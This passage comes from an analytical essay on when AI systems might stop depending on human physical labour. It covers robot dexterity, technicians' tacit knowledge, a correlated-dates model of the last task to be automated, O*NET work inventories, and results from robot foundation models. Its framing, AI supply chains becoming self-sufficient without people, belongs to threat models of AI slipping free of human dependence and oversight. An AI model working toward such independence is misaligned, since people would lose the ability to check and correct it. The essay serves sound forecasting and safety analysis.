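Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on the technicians' knowledge before the technicians vanished. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate this work, though they have less reason to do so at small suppliers than at TSMC. Some of what the technicians know may also be hard to record, since they might not notice that they are reacting to a faint smell or a change in vibration.

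If AI systems instead had to relearn the work by trial and error, as in her other reply, they would have some advantages over Lee's survivors. They could share every result immediately, search old machine logs, and run experiments around the clock. But chips go through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, and a bad setting at one step may spoil wafers in a way that shows only much later. Greater intelligence would reduce the number of experiments needed, but it wouldn't make each one much faster.

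Together, the replies suggest that decades is too long an estimate for AI systems that have had time to prepare. They are less convincing for a sudden loss of people or for obscure suppliers whose work nobody recorded. Tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to expect some jobs to be automated later than most, even if robots learn to handle objects as well as people do.

### The precedent of grasping

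Robots have already gained one seemingly general skill without gaining the others. During the 2010s, several laboratories used deep learning to train robots to pick up almost any object they could see. Google's system, QT-Opt, took two or three years to develop. Some people hoped that programmers could treat picking things up as a ready-made command and build the rest of manipulation on it.

Eric Jang, who worked on robots at Google, explained why he doubted this in *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020). He filmed himself opening a resealable packet of dates, went through the video frame by frame, and counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds of footage. He judged how much force the plastic could take, changed his approach when the seal did not open, adjusted his grip as it slipped, and used his thumb knuckles to lever the packet open. He could not tell how many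 separate grasps he had made, or where a programmer would insert the command to pick something up.

If one team developed the other 13 skills in sequence, and each also took two or three years, opening the packet would take another 26 to 39 years. Jang concluded that robots were a very long way from matching people. He accepted that reliable picking could be worth billions of dollars in warehouses, but even picking up any object in any unstructured setting remained unsolved.

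Jang also warned against assuming that a robot that does a chore in one home can do it in another. A video showed a robot called Stretch opening a dryer and taking out the clothes. Jang's dryer opened the other way and stood close to a wall. He was not sure Stretch would fit, and he was certain that the PR2, another well-known robot, would block the door with its base. Even a single household task can vary enough between homes to need a different robot body.

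This history is strong evidence against the idea that mastering one manipulation skill brings the others with it, but much weaker evidence against the idea that one system could learn them all. Jang's 14 skills are a problem mainly for someone who has to build each one separately. He was criticising engineers who divide a task into steps and build a module for each, and he later added a link to a post on why he believed in end-to-end learning, in which one model learns the whole path from sensing to movement.

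Adding a skill also takes less work than it did in 2020. Most of Physical Intelligence's household tasks took hours of new data, whereas Google spent years on grasping. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the newer robot had already been trained broadly and still failed often. Even so, an estimate that multiplies the number of skills by two or three years now relies on an outdated figure.

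### Different tasks, one learner

Binder gives the best reply to the sceptics, accepting that the tasks are different and requiring only that one learner can pick them all up. A commenter on Inference Magazine's article similarly argues that people get fairly good at controlling an unfamiliar machine remotely after hours of practice, so a highly capable AI should too. The article argues that even the best possible learning method could not make today's robots do everything people do, because their bodies are too limited. Both claims could be true, since one AI might learn every trade but still have to wait for a suitable body in some of them.

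Redesigning the work, as Binder suggests, could also make the tasks less varied. Jang mentions dryer doors that a robot can open easily, or that open themselves. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, for example with bigger knobs. Such redesign would be easier in new factories than in the old mines, buildings and power lines that AI systems inherited from people.

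Researchers could test whether the three jobs in the table need different robot bodies by having an electrician, a miner and a chip technician each do a full day of their normal work through the same teleoperated robot. If all three managed it, only the software would be missing. If the electrician failed because the robot lacked a sense of touch, and the miner because its joints filled with grit, the sceptics would be right that the jobs need separate hardware advances.

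To test for a common learner, developers would have to train one model on many unrelated trades, adding them one at a time, and record how much new data each needs before the robot is reliable enough to work alone. If the twentieth trade needed far less data than the first, that would support Cotra and Binder's view. If it needed about as much, companies would still have to automate jobs one by one, even with a very good general model. The trades would have to include awkward ones such as cable repair, because success at twenty kinds of folding would reveal little about how a robot would do in a mine.

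Cotra and Lee would also watch what companies buy, but would interpret the figures differently. Lee treats humanoid robots as the warning sign. If robotics improved quickly while companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. If humanoids took over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. Cotra would count specialised machines as well. A chip factory that replaced 98 of every 100 workers with fixed machines would lead her to expect an earlier date, while Lee would want to know whether any robot on sale could replace the other two.

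## How closely the tasks must be linked for the threshold to be sharp

Cotra and Lee could both be right about robots. One general advance might let machines take over most tasks within a year or two, as Cotra expects, while a few tasks still needed people for decades, as Lee expects. Whether AI's reliance on people would end abruptly depends on how closely the tasks are linked and which is automated last. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the possibilities, though neither Cotra nor Lee uses it.

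### One shared factor

Suppose AI systems and their supply chains depend on n physical tasks, and let Tᵢ be the date when machines can do task i without people. The model sets

Tᵢ = mᵢ + s(√r·Z + √(1−r)·eᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the expected date for task i. Z is the common factor, a random number that affects every task. It might represent how early or late someone develops a robot model whose skills transfer widely. The number eᵢ affects only task i, and might represent trouble with grit in a mining robot's joints. Z and all the eᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

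The spread, s, is in years, and a task's date falls within s years of mᵢ about two times in three. The share of the variance that is common to all the tasks, r, runs from 0, where their dates are independent, to 1, where only the common factor matters. It is also the correlation between any two tasks' dates. The square roots keep each task's spread at s whatever the value of r, because variances add up and standard deviations do not.

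Credit-risk models have the same form. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, splits each borrower's fortunes into a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and a part specific to the company. A bank with thousands of similar loans cares about the share that default, so one unusual company hardly matters. If AI systems need every task done, however, a single unusual task can determine when they reach the threshold.

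That weakest-link idea comes from Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The paper multiplies the qualities of the tasks in a production process instead of adding them, so a single task done at zero quality makes the whole product worthless. In the model here, independence from people therefore comes only when the last task is automated, at the largest Tᵢ.

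Suppose every task has the same expected date. The common factor moves all the dates by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between the latest date and the average. The expected gap is s√(1−r) times the expected value of the largest eᵢ. For n normal draws, that value is n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹dx, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. For a hundred draws it is 2.51, which is half the expected distance between the smallest and largest draws (5.015) given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). With a hundred tasks and a spread of ten years, the last task is expected to trail the average by about 25√(1−r) years.

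| Common share of variance (r) | Average wait from the mean date to the last task | Average wait from the first task to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 35 years |
| 0.9 | 8 years | 16 years |
| 0.99 | 2.5 years | 5 years |

Even a correlation (r) of 0.9 leaves nearly a third of the delay that unrelated tasks would have, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32. To shorten the delay to less than five years, r has to exceed 0.96, and getting it below one year requires an r of about 0.998.

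The number of tasks matters much less. If r is 0, the last of ten tasks trails the average by 15 years and the last of a thousand by 32. Dividing the work into hundreds of narrow jobs rather than dozens of broad ones therefore lengthens the lag only modestly.

### Ninety tasks together and ten apart

The table treats all the tasks alike. More plausibly, a large group of tasks depends on dexterity and a few depend on something else, such as a chip technician's tacit knowledge. Suppose 90 tasks depend almost entirely on the common factor, so they are automated on nearly the same date, and the other ten are independent of that factor and of each other. Each of the hundred tasks has the same expected automation date, with a spread of ten years.

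When the cluster of 90 arrives, the share of tasks that machines can do rises on average from 5% to 95%, because on average about half of the other ten have already arrived. Anyone watching that share would see a sharp threshold, but the last task arrives on average about 16 years after the cluster. That average includes the cases where the cluster comes last and there is no wait. This happens only one time in eleven, because the cluster and the ten other tasks have eleven independent dates, each equally likely to be the latest.

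Even one outlying task can keep the threshold from being sharp. Half the time it is automated before the cluster and causes no delay, but otherwise it follows an average of 11 years later.

AI's reliance on people would end abruptly only if the tasks in the dexterity cluster were automated close together and after all the others. The cluster would be more likely to come last if dexterity were harder to achieve than everything else. If its expected date were ten years after that of the other ten tasks, it would come last about a third of the time, rising to about two-thirds if the gap were twenty years.

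Rapid progress in robot dexterity can therefore weaken the case for a sharp threshold. If Levine is right that a robot able to run a household is only a few years away, there will be less time before then to deal with tacit knowledge, dirt and unusual tools, so one of those is more likely to be the final obstacle. The case is strongest if robot hands stay clumsy until machines can do nearly everything else. Binder's version, in which general intelligence deals with all the obstacles, avoids this problem unless some task also needs a body or local practice that takes years longer to provide.

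Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find a similar pattern in a model of the whole economy. Doing a task produces data, which makes machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. A core of closely related tasks, such as software work, produces data that mostly helps the core, so the core is automated quickly and the rest of the economy, the periphery, later. Stronger links within the core can delay the periphery's automation further, because the core becomes so productive that it draws capital away from the periphery. If that happened here, a tighter cluster could delay automation of the ten outlying tasks, which the simple model treats as independent of the cluster.

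Farboodi and colleagues also prove that if data from every task can help with every other, even through a chain of intermediate tasks, machines end up doing virtually everything. The links don't guarantee that this happens quickly. In a version without such links, with a fixed amount of capital and tasks that don't substitute for one another very easily, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time and η measures how much extra data improves the machines. In many of their simulations η is 0.2, which means that doubling the data makes machines about 15% more productive. The exponent is then −1/4, so if people did 4% of tasks after ten years on this path, they would still do 2% after 160 years.

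People keep these tasks because human labor is cheaper than machines, even though the machines could do the work. Cotra's definition would still count the AI systems as dependent on people. But the slow ending relies on capital being fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more machines, the economy can reach full automation in finite time.

### Uncertain together or close together

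Automation dates can be correlated without being close together. Suppose robots are expected to be able to replace cable on telephone poles in 2035 and service chip-making machines in 2050, and both dates depend entirely on the same advance in robot learning. Then r is 1. If the advance comes five years late, the dates become 2040 and 2055. A forecaster who learned one date would know the other exactly, but the tasks would still be automated 15 years apart. In the equation, the tasks have different mᵢ, and no value of r removes that difference.

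Unlinked tasks can also be automated close together if the spread in their dates is small. With a spread of one year instead of ten, the last of a hundred unlinked tasks with the same expected date would be automated only two and a half years after the average.

The arguments for a common factor mostly support a high r. If one learner can pick up every trade, a delay in building it will delay the automation of every trade. But the learner need not master them all in the same year. Cotra's comparison with language models bears more directly on whether the tasks would be automated close together, although the tasks those models took over together shared a supply of text and needed no bodies.

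*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which a single driver, growth in computing power, automates two kinds of work decades apart. Computing power grows by about 22% a year, and machines take over each kind of work once there is enough computing to replace everyone doing it. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work requires ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. Machines can then take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The example has no random variation, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in computing requirements.

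The 80-year gap is not a reliable forecast, because Bara describes the inputs as rough estimates and the gap follows directly from the assumed ratio. But the example does show that a common factor that speeds up all progress can bring unequal tasks closer together, which the simple model misses. If computing power grew by 49% a year instead, both waits and the gap between them would halve. Z only shifts the tasks' dates by the same number of years. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent overall, which could have this effect on any task held up by a lack of intelligence. It would do less for a task that has to wait for a new mine or a long wear test.

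The choice of deadline can also make tasks look more closely linked than they are. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, illustrates this with a married couple who are both 50. One spouse's death within a year is very weak evidence that the other will die in that year too, but both are almost certain to die within a hundred years. Li therefore measures the correlation between the dates themselves. Similarly, two tasks might both be automatable by 2150 but become so sixty years apart. A forecast that robots will do "all physical work" by some distant year doesn't imply that people will stop being necessary all at once.

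The sharpness of the threshold depends on more than the correlation between dates. Li points out that many joint distributions fit the same individual distributions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all hundred tasks depend on one capability and arrive on the same date, and a 10% chance that they are unrelated. Each date on its own has the same bell curve as before, and any two dates have a correlation of 0.9, as in the third row of the table. But in the first case there is no wait for the last task, and in the second the wait is 25 years, so the average wait is 2.5 years instead of 8.

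This mixture may describe the actual dispute better than any single value of r. Cotra and Lee disagree about what kind of problem physical work is. Someone unsure which of them is right should expect either a very short wait or a very long one, which a single figure such as "90% correlated" would hide.

### Changing the assumptions

The model's bell curves make a task as likely to be automated ten years early as ten years late. Real projects may have more room to run late than early. An exponential distribution has a long tail of late dates. If the dates followed one with the same spread, the last of a hundred unrelated tasks would be automated about 42 years after the average date, instead of 25.

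Some tasks may never be automatable, a possibility that a bell curve leaves out. Bara allows for it by letting some physical tasks require infinite computing power, in which case people keep those jobs permanently. If each of a hundred tasks had an independent 1% chance of never being automatable, the chance that at least one would remain would be 63%. If the same obstacle affected them all, the chance would be only 1%. Links between tasks therefore affect whether any tasks remain for people, as well as how abruptly the change comes.

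The list of tasks is also fixed, but self-sufficient AI has to grow and would meet new kinds of work. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people could keep a temporary advantage in new tasks because they learn from fewer examples than machines do. How long that advantage lasts depends on how fast new tasks appear and how much data from older tasks helps machines learn them. If one new task appeared each year and each took three years to automate, people would always be doing about three tasks, however tightly linked the original hundred were. If robots could learn new work in days, people would be needed for each new task only briefly.

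Engineers could also eliminate some tasks by redesigning the work. If they eliminated five of the ten outlying tasks at random, the average wait after the cluster would fall only from 16 years to 13. Eliminating the tasks furthest behind would shorten the wait more, but engineers would have to know which those were. That depends partly on whether hands and touch are a separate obstacle from software.

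Relaxing the assumption that every task is essential makes more difference. If the AI systems could do without whichever five tasks came last, the average wait after the cluster would fall from 16 years to about four. For a hundred unrelated tasks, the wait after the average date would fall from 25 years to 16. Assuming that the last five are dispensable is generous, because they may be the tasks that have no substitute. For example, AI systems might replace one insulating material with another, but they could not do without electricity.

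The model also leaves out how many people each task needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to track that number as it shrinks. Suppose it is 20 million. If they are spread evenly over the hundred tasks, two million of them work on the ten outlying tasks. But if those ten are rare trades with a hundred workers each, only a thousand people are left once machines have taken over everything else. The number could fall from millions to a thousand almost at once and then stay there for years. The AI systems would not be self-sufficient, but they would need few enough people to worry Cotra.

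Finally, Tᵢ is the date when a machine could do a task, but companies might not automate tasks one at a time. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to this decision. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others, so automating one task changes what a company would gain from automating the next. The most profitable choice may be to automate several together or none. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a related effect. Handing work back and forth between AI and people is costly, so improving the AI at a single step brings little benefit until it is good enough to do a longer run of steps.

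Bundling of this kind could produce a sharp threshold without any common factor. If companies kept their workers until machines could do a whole process, the number of people needed would drop suddenly even if r were 0, but only once the last task in the process could be automated. Factories already combine robots with people, so companies don't always wait. Where they did wait, the number of workers would be a poor guide to how close machines were to replacing them.

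## How much of the remaining work needs hands

The argument for a sharp threshold assumes that most of the physical work people still do for AI systems needs dexterous manipulation in unstructured settings. Two recent inventories of human work allow a rough test of that assumption. Both use O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into the things people do in them. This breakdown matters because most jobs mix manual and mental work. An electrician also writes invoices, and a plant manager sometimes climbs a ladder to inspect a leak.

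According to *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the database describes work at several levels of detail. Tasks are the most detailed level, and a task often belongs to a single occupation. Work activities are broader, and many occupations may share one. One of the inventories counts tasks and the other counts activities.

### The work of an economy that builds robots

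Binder made the first inventory, to find out whether people who already had AGI would also know what machines to build in place of human workers. He used US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimates of what chips and robots would cost. From these he worked out what an economy would look like if it existed only to make more of itself, with chips and robots supplying the labour and every process otherwise unchanged. Such an economy is mostly heavy industry, such as construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers, and needs almost no waiters, doctors, teachers or lawyers.

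This is close to what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. Binder's inventory therefore suits the premise better than a count of all jobs would, since robots could run a power plant even if they were very bad at looking after children.

Binder broke down the occupations this economy needs into O*NET's detailed work activities and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. He then sorted the activities into five categories by what an AI with human-level intelligence would need to take them over. The table combines two of the categories and splits the manual one by workplace.

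| Kind of work | Share of the work | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without people, or possible remotely | about 53% | No body |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and a link to the controls |
| Perceiving, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone to carry them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16% | A machine that can move and handle things |
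| Manual work in the field | about 11% | The same, mobile and weatherproof |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% | The same, able to work in awkward spaces |

The remote work is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. A robot with perfect hands but little intelligence would leave all of it to people, so, on these figures, dexterity alone could not end AI's reliance on human labour.

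The premise, however, concerns only physical work, which consists of operating machines, perceiving and manual work and makes up 47% of the total. Manual work is 70% of this physical work, so the premise is right if all manual work needs dexterity in unstructured settings. On a strict reading it is false, because half of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers control the layout, the lighting and the flow of parts. The other half, in the field and in maintenance, is only about a third of the physical work.

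That reading is probably too strict. Even in an orderly factory, the work still done by hand is the work that engineers could not make orderly. Binder mentions picking scattered parts out of a bin, which is an unstructured setting for a robot gripper, as well as packing goods of different shapes and handling anything soft.

Field work raises the opposite problem, because much of it is unstructured but doesn't need nimble fingers. On a construction site, excavators and pumps already do most of the digging and pouring. People still join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcing bars, and catch and bolt hanging beams. Binder calls this work coarse and heavy. It needs strength and reach more than delicate handling, but his category of "movement and manual dexterity" covers carrying a pipe as well as threading a wire. The true share of dexterous work in unstructured settings could therefore be well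 below or well above a third of the physical work. Binder says that the rigorous approach to construction would be grading each task, and that he has not done so.

Maintenance and repair fit the premise best. Breakdowns are irregular, and the repairer has to work around what others have built, often in a cramped space. But this is only 6% of the work, and Binder warns that the boundaries between categories are approximate. Factory workers spend some of their time on repairs, and much of what maintenance workers do is routine servicing. He also regards diagnosis as a job for the AI's intelligence, so the robot's body would only have to reach the fault and repair it. He guesses that if everything had to be automated today, an AGI would fail at a few per cent of the tasks, mostly delicate work and jobs done by feel.

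### What today's robots can do, and where

The second inventory, *What work can robots do?* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic, covers all paid work in the United States. It assesses what existing robots can do rather than what a future AI might do. It defines a robot as any autonomous machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving taxis as well as factory arms.

The study covered about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, according to a Korean news report (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). The researchers weighted each task by the time it takes and the number of people in the occupation. On this basis, physical tasks take up 46% of American working time.

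Claude did much of the grading. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article on the study, explains that the company used Claude to assess what each job involves, how long the tasks take, and what robots can do. Where Claude had no direct example of a robot doing a task, it sometimes inferred the grade from similar work.

The grades have four levels, which depend on where a robot can do the task:

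- No existing robot can do it anywhere.
- A robot can do it only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line.
- A robot can do it in a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse.
- A robot can do it in an unpredictable place, such as a public street.

Robots can do 74% of the physical work at one of the upper three levels. That work takes up 34% of Americans' working time (0.74 × 46%), and physical work that no robot can do takes up another 12%. Anthropic adds that robots can do the 34% "mostly in limited settings". "Mostly" means more than half, so tasks that robots can do only in limited settings take up more than 17% of working time, which is more than the share taken up by tasks they cannot do at all.

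This suggests that robots' biggest shortcoming, across the whole economy, is that they cope poorly with places nobody has arranged for them. A robot that seals boxes at a packing station can handle the tape and the cardboard, but it might be useless in the back room of a small shop, where the boxes vary in size and a bicycle is in the way.

The levels don't completely separate place from skill, though, because arranging a place often makes the handling easier. If a clamp holds a connector at the right angle, the robot only has to push the plug in. Without the clamp, it must find the connector, steady it and feel whether the plug is straight. A grader would record that the robot can do the job in one place but not the other, even though it fails in the second because it lacks dexterity. Some of the 17% or more is therefore a shortage of hand skill.

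Repair work also departs from the general pattern. According to Anthropic, existing robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled environments. The robots lack the skill, so tidying up the workplace would not be enough. Nursing is similar, but an economy of AI systems and robots would need an enormous amount of repair and no nurses. The national average therefore probably understates how much hand skill matters to AI's supply chain.

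### Whether coping with disorder is one capability

If the main obstacle for robots is places that haven't been arranged for them, many tasks might depend on the same ability to cope with disorder. A robot that could do anywhere what robots now do only in specially arranged places would take over a great deal of work at once, even without better hands.

But disorder takes many forms. A self-driving car has to predict what a cyclist will do. A repair robot in an old factory has to find a valve behind hoses that aren't on any drawing, and a mining robot has to keep working when mud covers its cameras. Waymo's cars already handle public streets, the example of the highest level, but this has not brought robots noticeably closer to finding the valve. The mud is partly a hardware problem, which better software can't fully solve.

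The problems share some elements, since each robot has to recognise unfamiliar objects, notice when its plan is failing and try something else. Developers may also be converging on one way to teach these abilities. Epoch AI reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained foundation model instead of training a new one for each task. That makes a common solution more plausible, though tasks learned by the same method can still require different skills, as Physical Intelligence found with coffee and boxes.

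Companies can also close some of the gap by redesigning the work, as Binder suggests. In a new plant with cable runs that a machine can reach and parts that align themselves, a robot could do jobs it couldn't do in an old building.

This would make the change more gradual. If robots took over the work as new plants replaced old ones, the pace would depend on how fast new plants were built, and no single advance would trigger the change. Some jobs in disorderly places, such as clearing a road after a storm, would also remain.

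### Why the two sets of shares cannot be compared

Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time by Anthropic's count, and 47% of the work in Binder's industrial economy needs a body or sensors. The two inventories match here by coincidence, since an economy of factories, mines and building sites ought to be more physical than one that also has banks and universities. One likely reason Binder's figure is not higher is that he removes everything that an AI could do remotely or that would have no purpose without people.

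A second pair of figures is even more misleading, because they are nearly equal but measure different things. Binder classes 33% of the work as manual, meaning that an AI would need a capable body to do it. Anthropic puts 34% of working time within the abilities of robots, meaning that robots can already do that work somewhere. Much of the driving in Anthropic's figure would fall outside Binder's, because Binder counts it as operating machines.

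The units differ as well. Suppose a mechanic spends an hour reading a wiring diagram and an hour replacing a motor. A list of tasks may separate the two, while a broader activity such as "repairing equipment" covers both. Anyone who has to put that activity in a single category will count the hour with the diagram as manual work.

Estimates of how much work robots can do differ widely, even when they seem to measure the same thing. In November 2025 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing robots could in theory handle 13% of US work hours, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Anthropic's figure ten months later was 34%. Robots did not improve that much in between, since Anthropic estimates that they have historically become able to do only about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. Most of the difference must come from how each study defined a robot, physical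 work, or the ability to do it. McKinsey may have given less credit for work that robots can do only in places built for them.

### The claim that nearly all work needs hands

Geordie Rose, co-founder and former chief executive of the humanlike-robot developer Sanctuary AI, gives a much higher figure. In the company's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, he writes that 98.6% of all work requires such precise hand dexterity that conventional robots cannot help with it. He gives no source or method. He also had a commercial interest in a high figure, because he argues that humanlike hands are the key to general-purpose robots, and his company was building such hands.

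The figure cannot be right as a share of working time. By Anthropic's count, more than half of American working time is not physical, and conventional robots already do some of the physical work, such as welding cars and moving goods around warehouses.

Rose may instead have meant the share of jobs that involve precise handwork at some point, which could be very high even if the share of time were modest. With 19,000 tasks in 900 occupations, the average occupation has about 21 tasks. If 18% of all tasks needed precise hands and were scattered among occupations at random, the chance that an average occupation had at least one of them would be 1 − 0.82²¹, or about 98%. The true figure would be lower because real handwork is concentrated in certain trades. But the calculation shows how a robot without good hands could do most of the work in the economy and still take over almost no jobs completely.

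That would fit Lee's picture of people doing the last few per cent of each job. It also makes Rose's claim more relevant than it is as a statement about hours, but without a method, nobody can tell whether 98.6% is even roughly right.

### Hidden steps, AI graders and rare jobs

A short description of a task can leave out the hardest parts. 中村 gives the example of welding. A robot may be able to make the weld, but someone or something also has to position the heavy parts, reach awkward places, and check the finished joint. A grader who considers only the weld will overestimate how much of the job the robot can do.

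Jang's packet of dates shows how quickly such omissions add up. He counted about 14 skills in opening it, an action that a database of tasks would hardly list. Robots that had mastered 95% of the skills that physical work requires could complete only about half of the tasks that needed 14 skills, if the missing skills were scattered at random (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). It is also possible to overestimate the work that needs hands, because a robot with a tool bolted to its arm can skip some of the steps that a person needs.

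Using an AI model as the grader makes it practical to assess 19,000 tasks consistently. Random mistakes by Claude would largely cancel out across so many tasks, but a consistent bias would remain. For example, if Claude gave too much weight to companies' demonstration videos, it would overrate robots in task after task, and a larger database would not help. There is some evidence for the grades, since wages and employment fell further over the past fifty years in the jobs that Anthropic rates as more exposed to robots. That supports the ranking of jobs more than it supports the 34%, because a grader that overrated robots everywhere could still rank the jobs correctly.

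Binder's categories depend on a different judgement, about what a future AI could do. If he overestimates how much remote work it could do, some of the 53% will still need people, however good robot hands become.

Both inventories also describe existing American jobs. The most advanced chip factories are mostly in Taiwan, so the technicians Lee worries about may barely appear in either inventory. O*NET also doesn't list work that does not exist yet. In an economy with hundreds of millions of robots, repairing them could make maintenance a much larger share of the work than 6%.

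The most serious limitation is that neither inventory shows which tasks are bottlenecks. Maintenance and repair make up only 6% of the work in Binder's inventory, but without them the other 94% would stop fairly soon as machines broke down. A trade with a hundred workers might be just as necessary and still be too small to show up.

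## Whether robot skills carry over to new tasks and places

No company is likely to build a robot for a trade with only a hundred workers, so robots will take over such a trade early only if skills they learned elsewhere carry over to it. If dexterity is one capability, as the argument's second premise assumes, a robot that is good at many tasks should already be fairly good at the next one. Developers can now test this prediction on robot foundation models.

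### From a camera image to a movement

To build RT-2, which it announced in July 2023, Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further to produce robot movements directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 language model that could do a wide variety of tasks without separate training for each.

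Models of this kind, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the shoes in the cabinet" and return a short sequence of motor commands. The robot carries out the commands, its cameras take new pictures, and the model computes the next sequence.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in July 2026, has two main parts, as the company's paper *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) explains. The larger part is an existing model that already relates pictures to words. The smaller part turns its output into movement. It begins with random numbers in place of a movement, a, and improves them in five steps:

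a ← a + 0.2·v(a, o, l, s, τ)

Here o stands for the camera images, l for the instruction, s for the current state of the robot's body, and τ for how far the process has progressed, from 0 to 1. The function v gives the direction in which to change the movement. Xiaomi trained the network to compute v by blending recorded movements with random noise and having the network predict the direction back to the recording.

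Xiaomi trained the model in two stages. For pretraining, the company collected over 100,000 hours of recordings of people working with handheld grippers and cameras in homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoors. This required no robots, so the data was much cheaper to gather. Another AI model described how the scene changed in every clip. The second stage used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to teach the model to move robot arms and follow instructions. Developers can then fine-tune the model for a particular job.

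World action models start instead from a model pretrained to generate video. They predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. If a gripper pulls on the corner of a towel, for example, the predicted frames should show the cloth lifting and folding over. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts the scene's future appearance, its three-dimensional shape and what the objects in it are. It can also skip these predictions and produce only the robot's movement, which is faster.

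The two designs overlap. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, but a small world model can give it an image of how the scene should look after the next step. General language models can also direct a robot through a vision-language-action model. Anthropic found that this works far better than having the language models control the arm themselves.

### Four kinds of transfer

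A robot that has learned to fold towels in one house might transfer the skill in four ways:

- **New objects:** it folds a thicker towel that it has never handled.
- **New places:** it folds towels in another house, where the only flat surface is a bed.
- **New tasks:** it puts a cover on a pillow without any training in how to do so.
- **New bodies:** the same model folds towels with longer arms or a different gripper.

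If robot skills carried over only to new objects and places, robots trained in one trade could do it around the world, but someone would still have to train them separately for every other trade. The second premise requires skills to carry over to new tasks, or at least to greatly reduce the training each new task requires. Transfer to new robot bodies matters too, since a quartz mine and a chip factory may need different machines.

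### Whether other work is useful practice

If tasks share a common factor, practice at one should help with another. A direct way to check is to train two models on the same examples of a task and give only one of them broad training beforehand. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes a large experiment of this kind by the Toyota Research Institute. The institute compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with models that had each learned only one task. Across 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

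If the tasks had nothing in common, the broad training should have given no benefit or made the models worse. However, "as well or better" could mean only a small benefit, and both kinds of model had been trained on the tasks Toyota tested.

Physical Intelligence did the reverse experiment in April 2025 with π0.5, a model that could clean kitchens and bedrooms "in entirely new homes". The company removed one source of training data at a time, but always kept about 400 hours of data from the kind of wheeled robot it used in the tests.

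| Training data | Success in familiar cases | Followed the instruction in unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 80% |
| Without the earlier collection from other robots | 67% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 33% |

A wheeled robot therefore learned a lot from robots with different bodies. Web data made almost no difference to success in familiar cases but helped the robot follow instructions in unfamiliar ones, perhaps because the model had learned the names of more objects from it.

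### Homes the robots had never entered

Xiaomi tested whether the benefit grows with the amount of broad training. It had its robots store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa, in places and with objects that were absent from the training data. The robots had been trained on the four tasks themselves. Without pretraining on movements, they succeeded in 26% of attempts. After 2,500 hours of pretraining they succeeded in 53%, and after 20,000 hours in 75%. A model twice as large reached 79%. (Xiaomi did not have enough computing power to run these comparisons on all 100,000 hours.)

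The success rate rose most for storing shoes, from zero without pretraining to 75% with 20,000 hours of it. Xiaomi found that pretraining helped most with tasks that involve a lot of contact. This is encouraging for the second premise, because contact is the hard part of dexterity.

The American company Figure announced a similar result on 17 September 2026 for Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanlike robot. Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had the robot tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). With the same task data but no pretraining, the same robot succeeded in 9% of attempts, or 8% according to Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026).

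腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot got credit only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. Both models had the same architecture and training settings, so the difference can be attributed to the pretraining. But Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so its term "zero-shot", which usually means without any examples, applies here only to the homes and objects.

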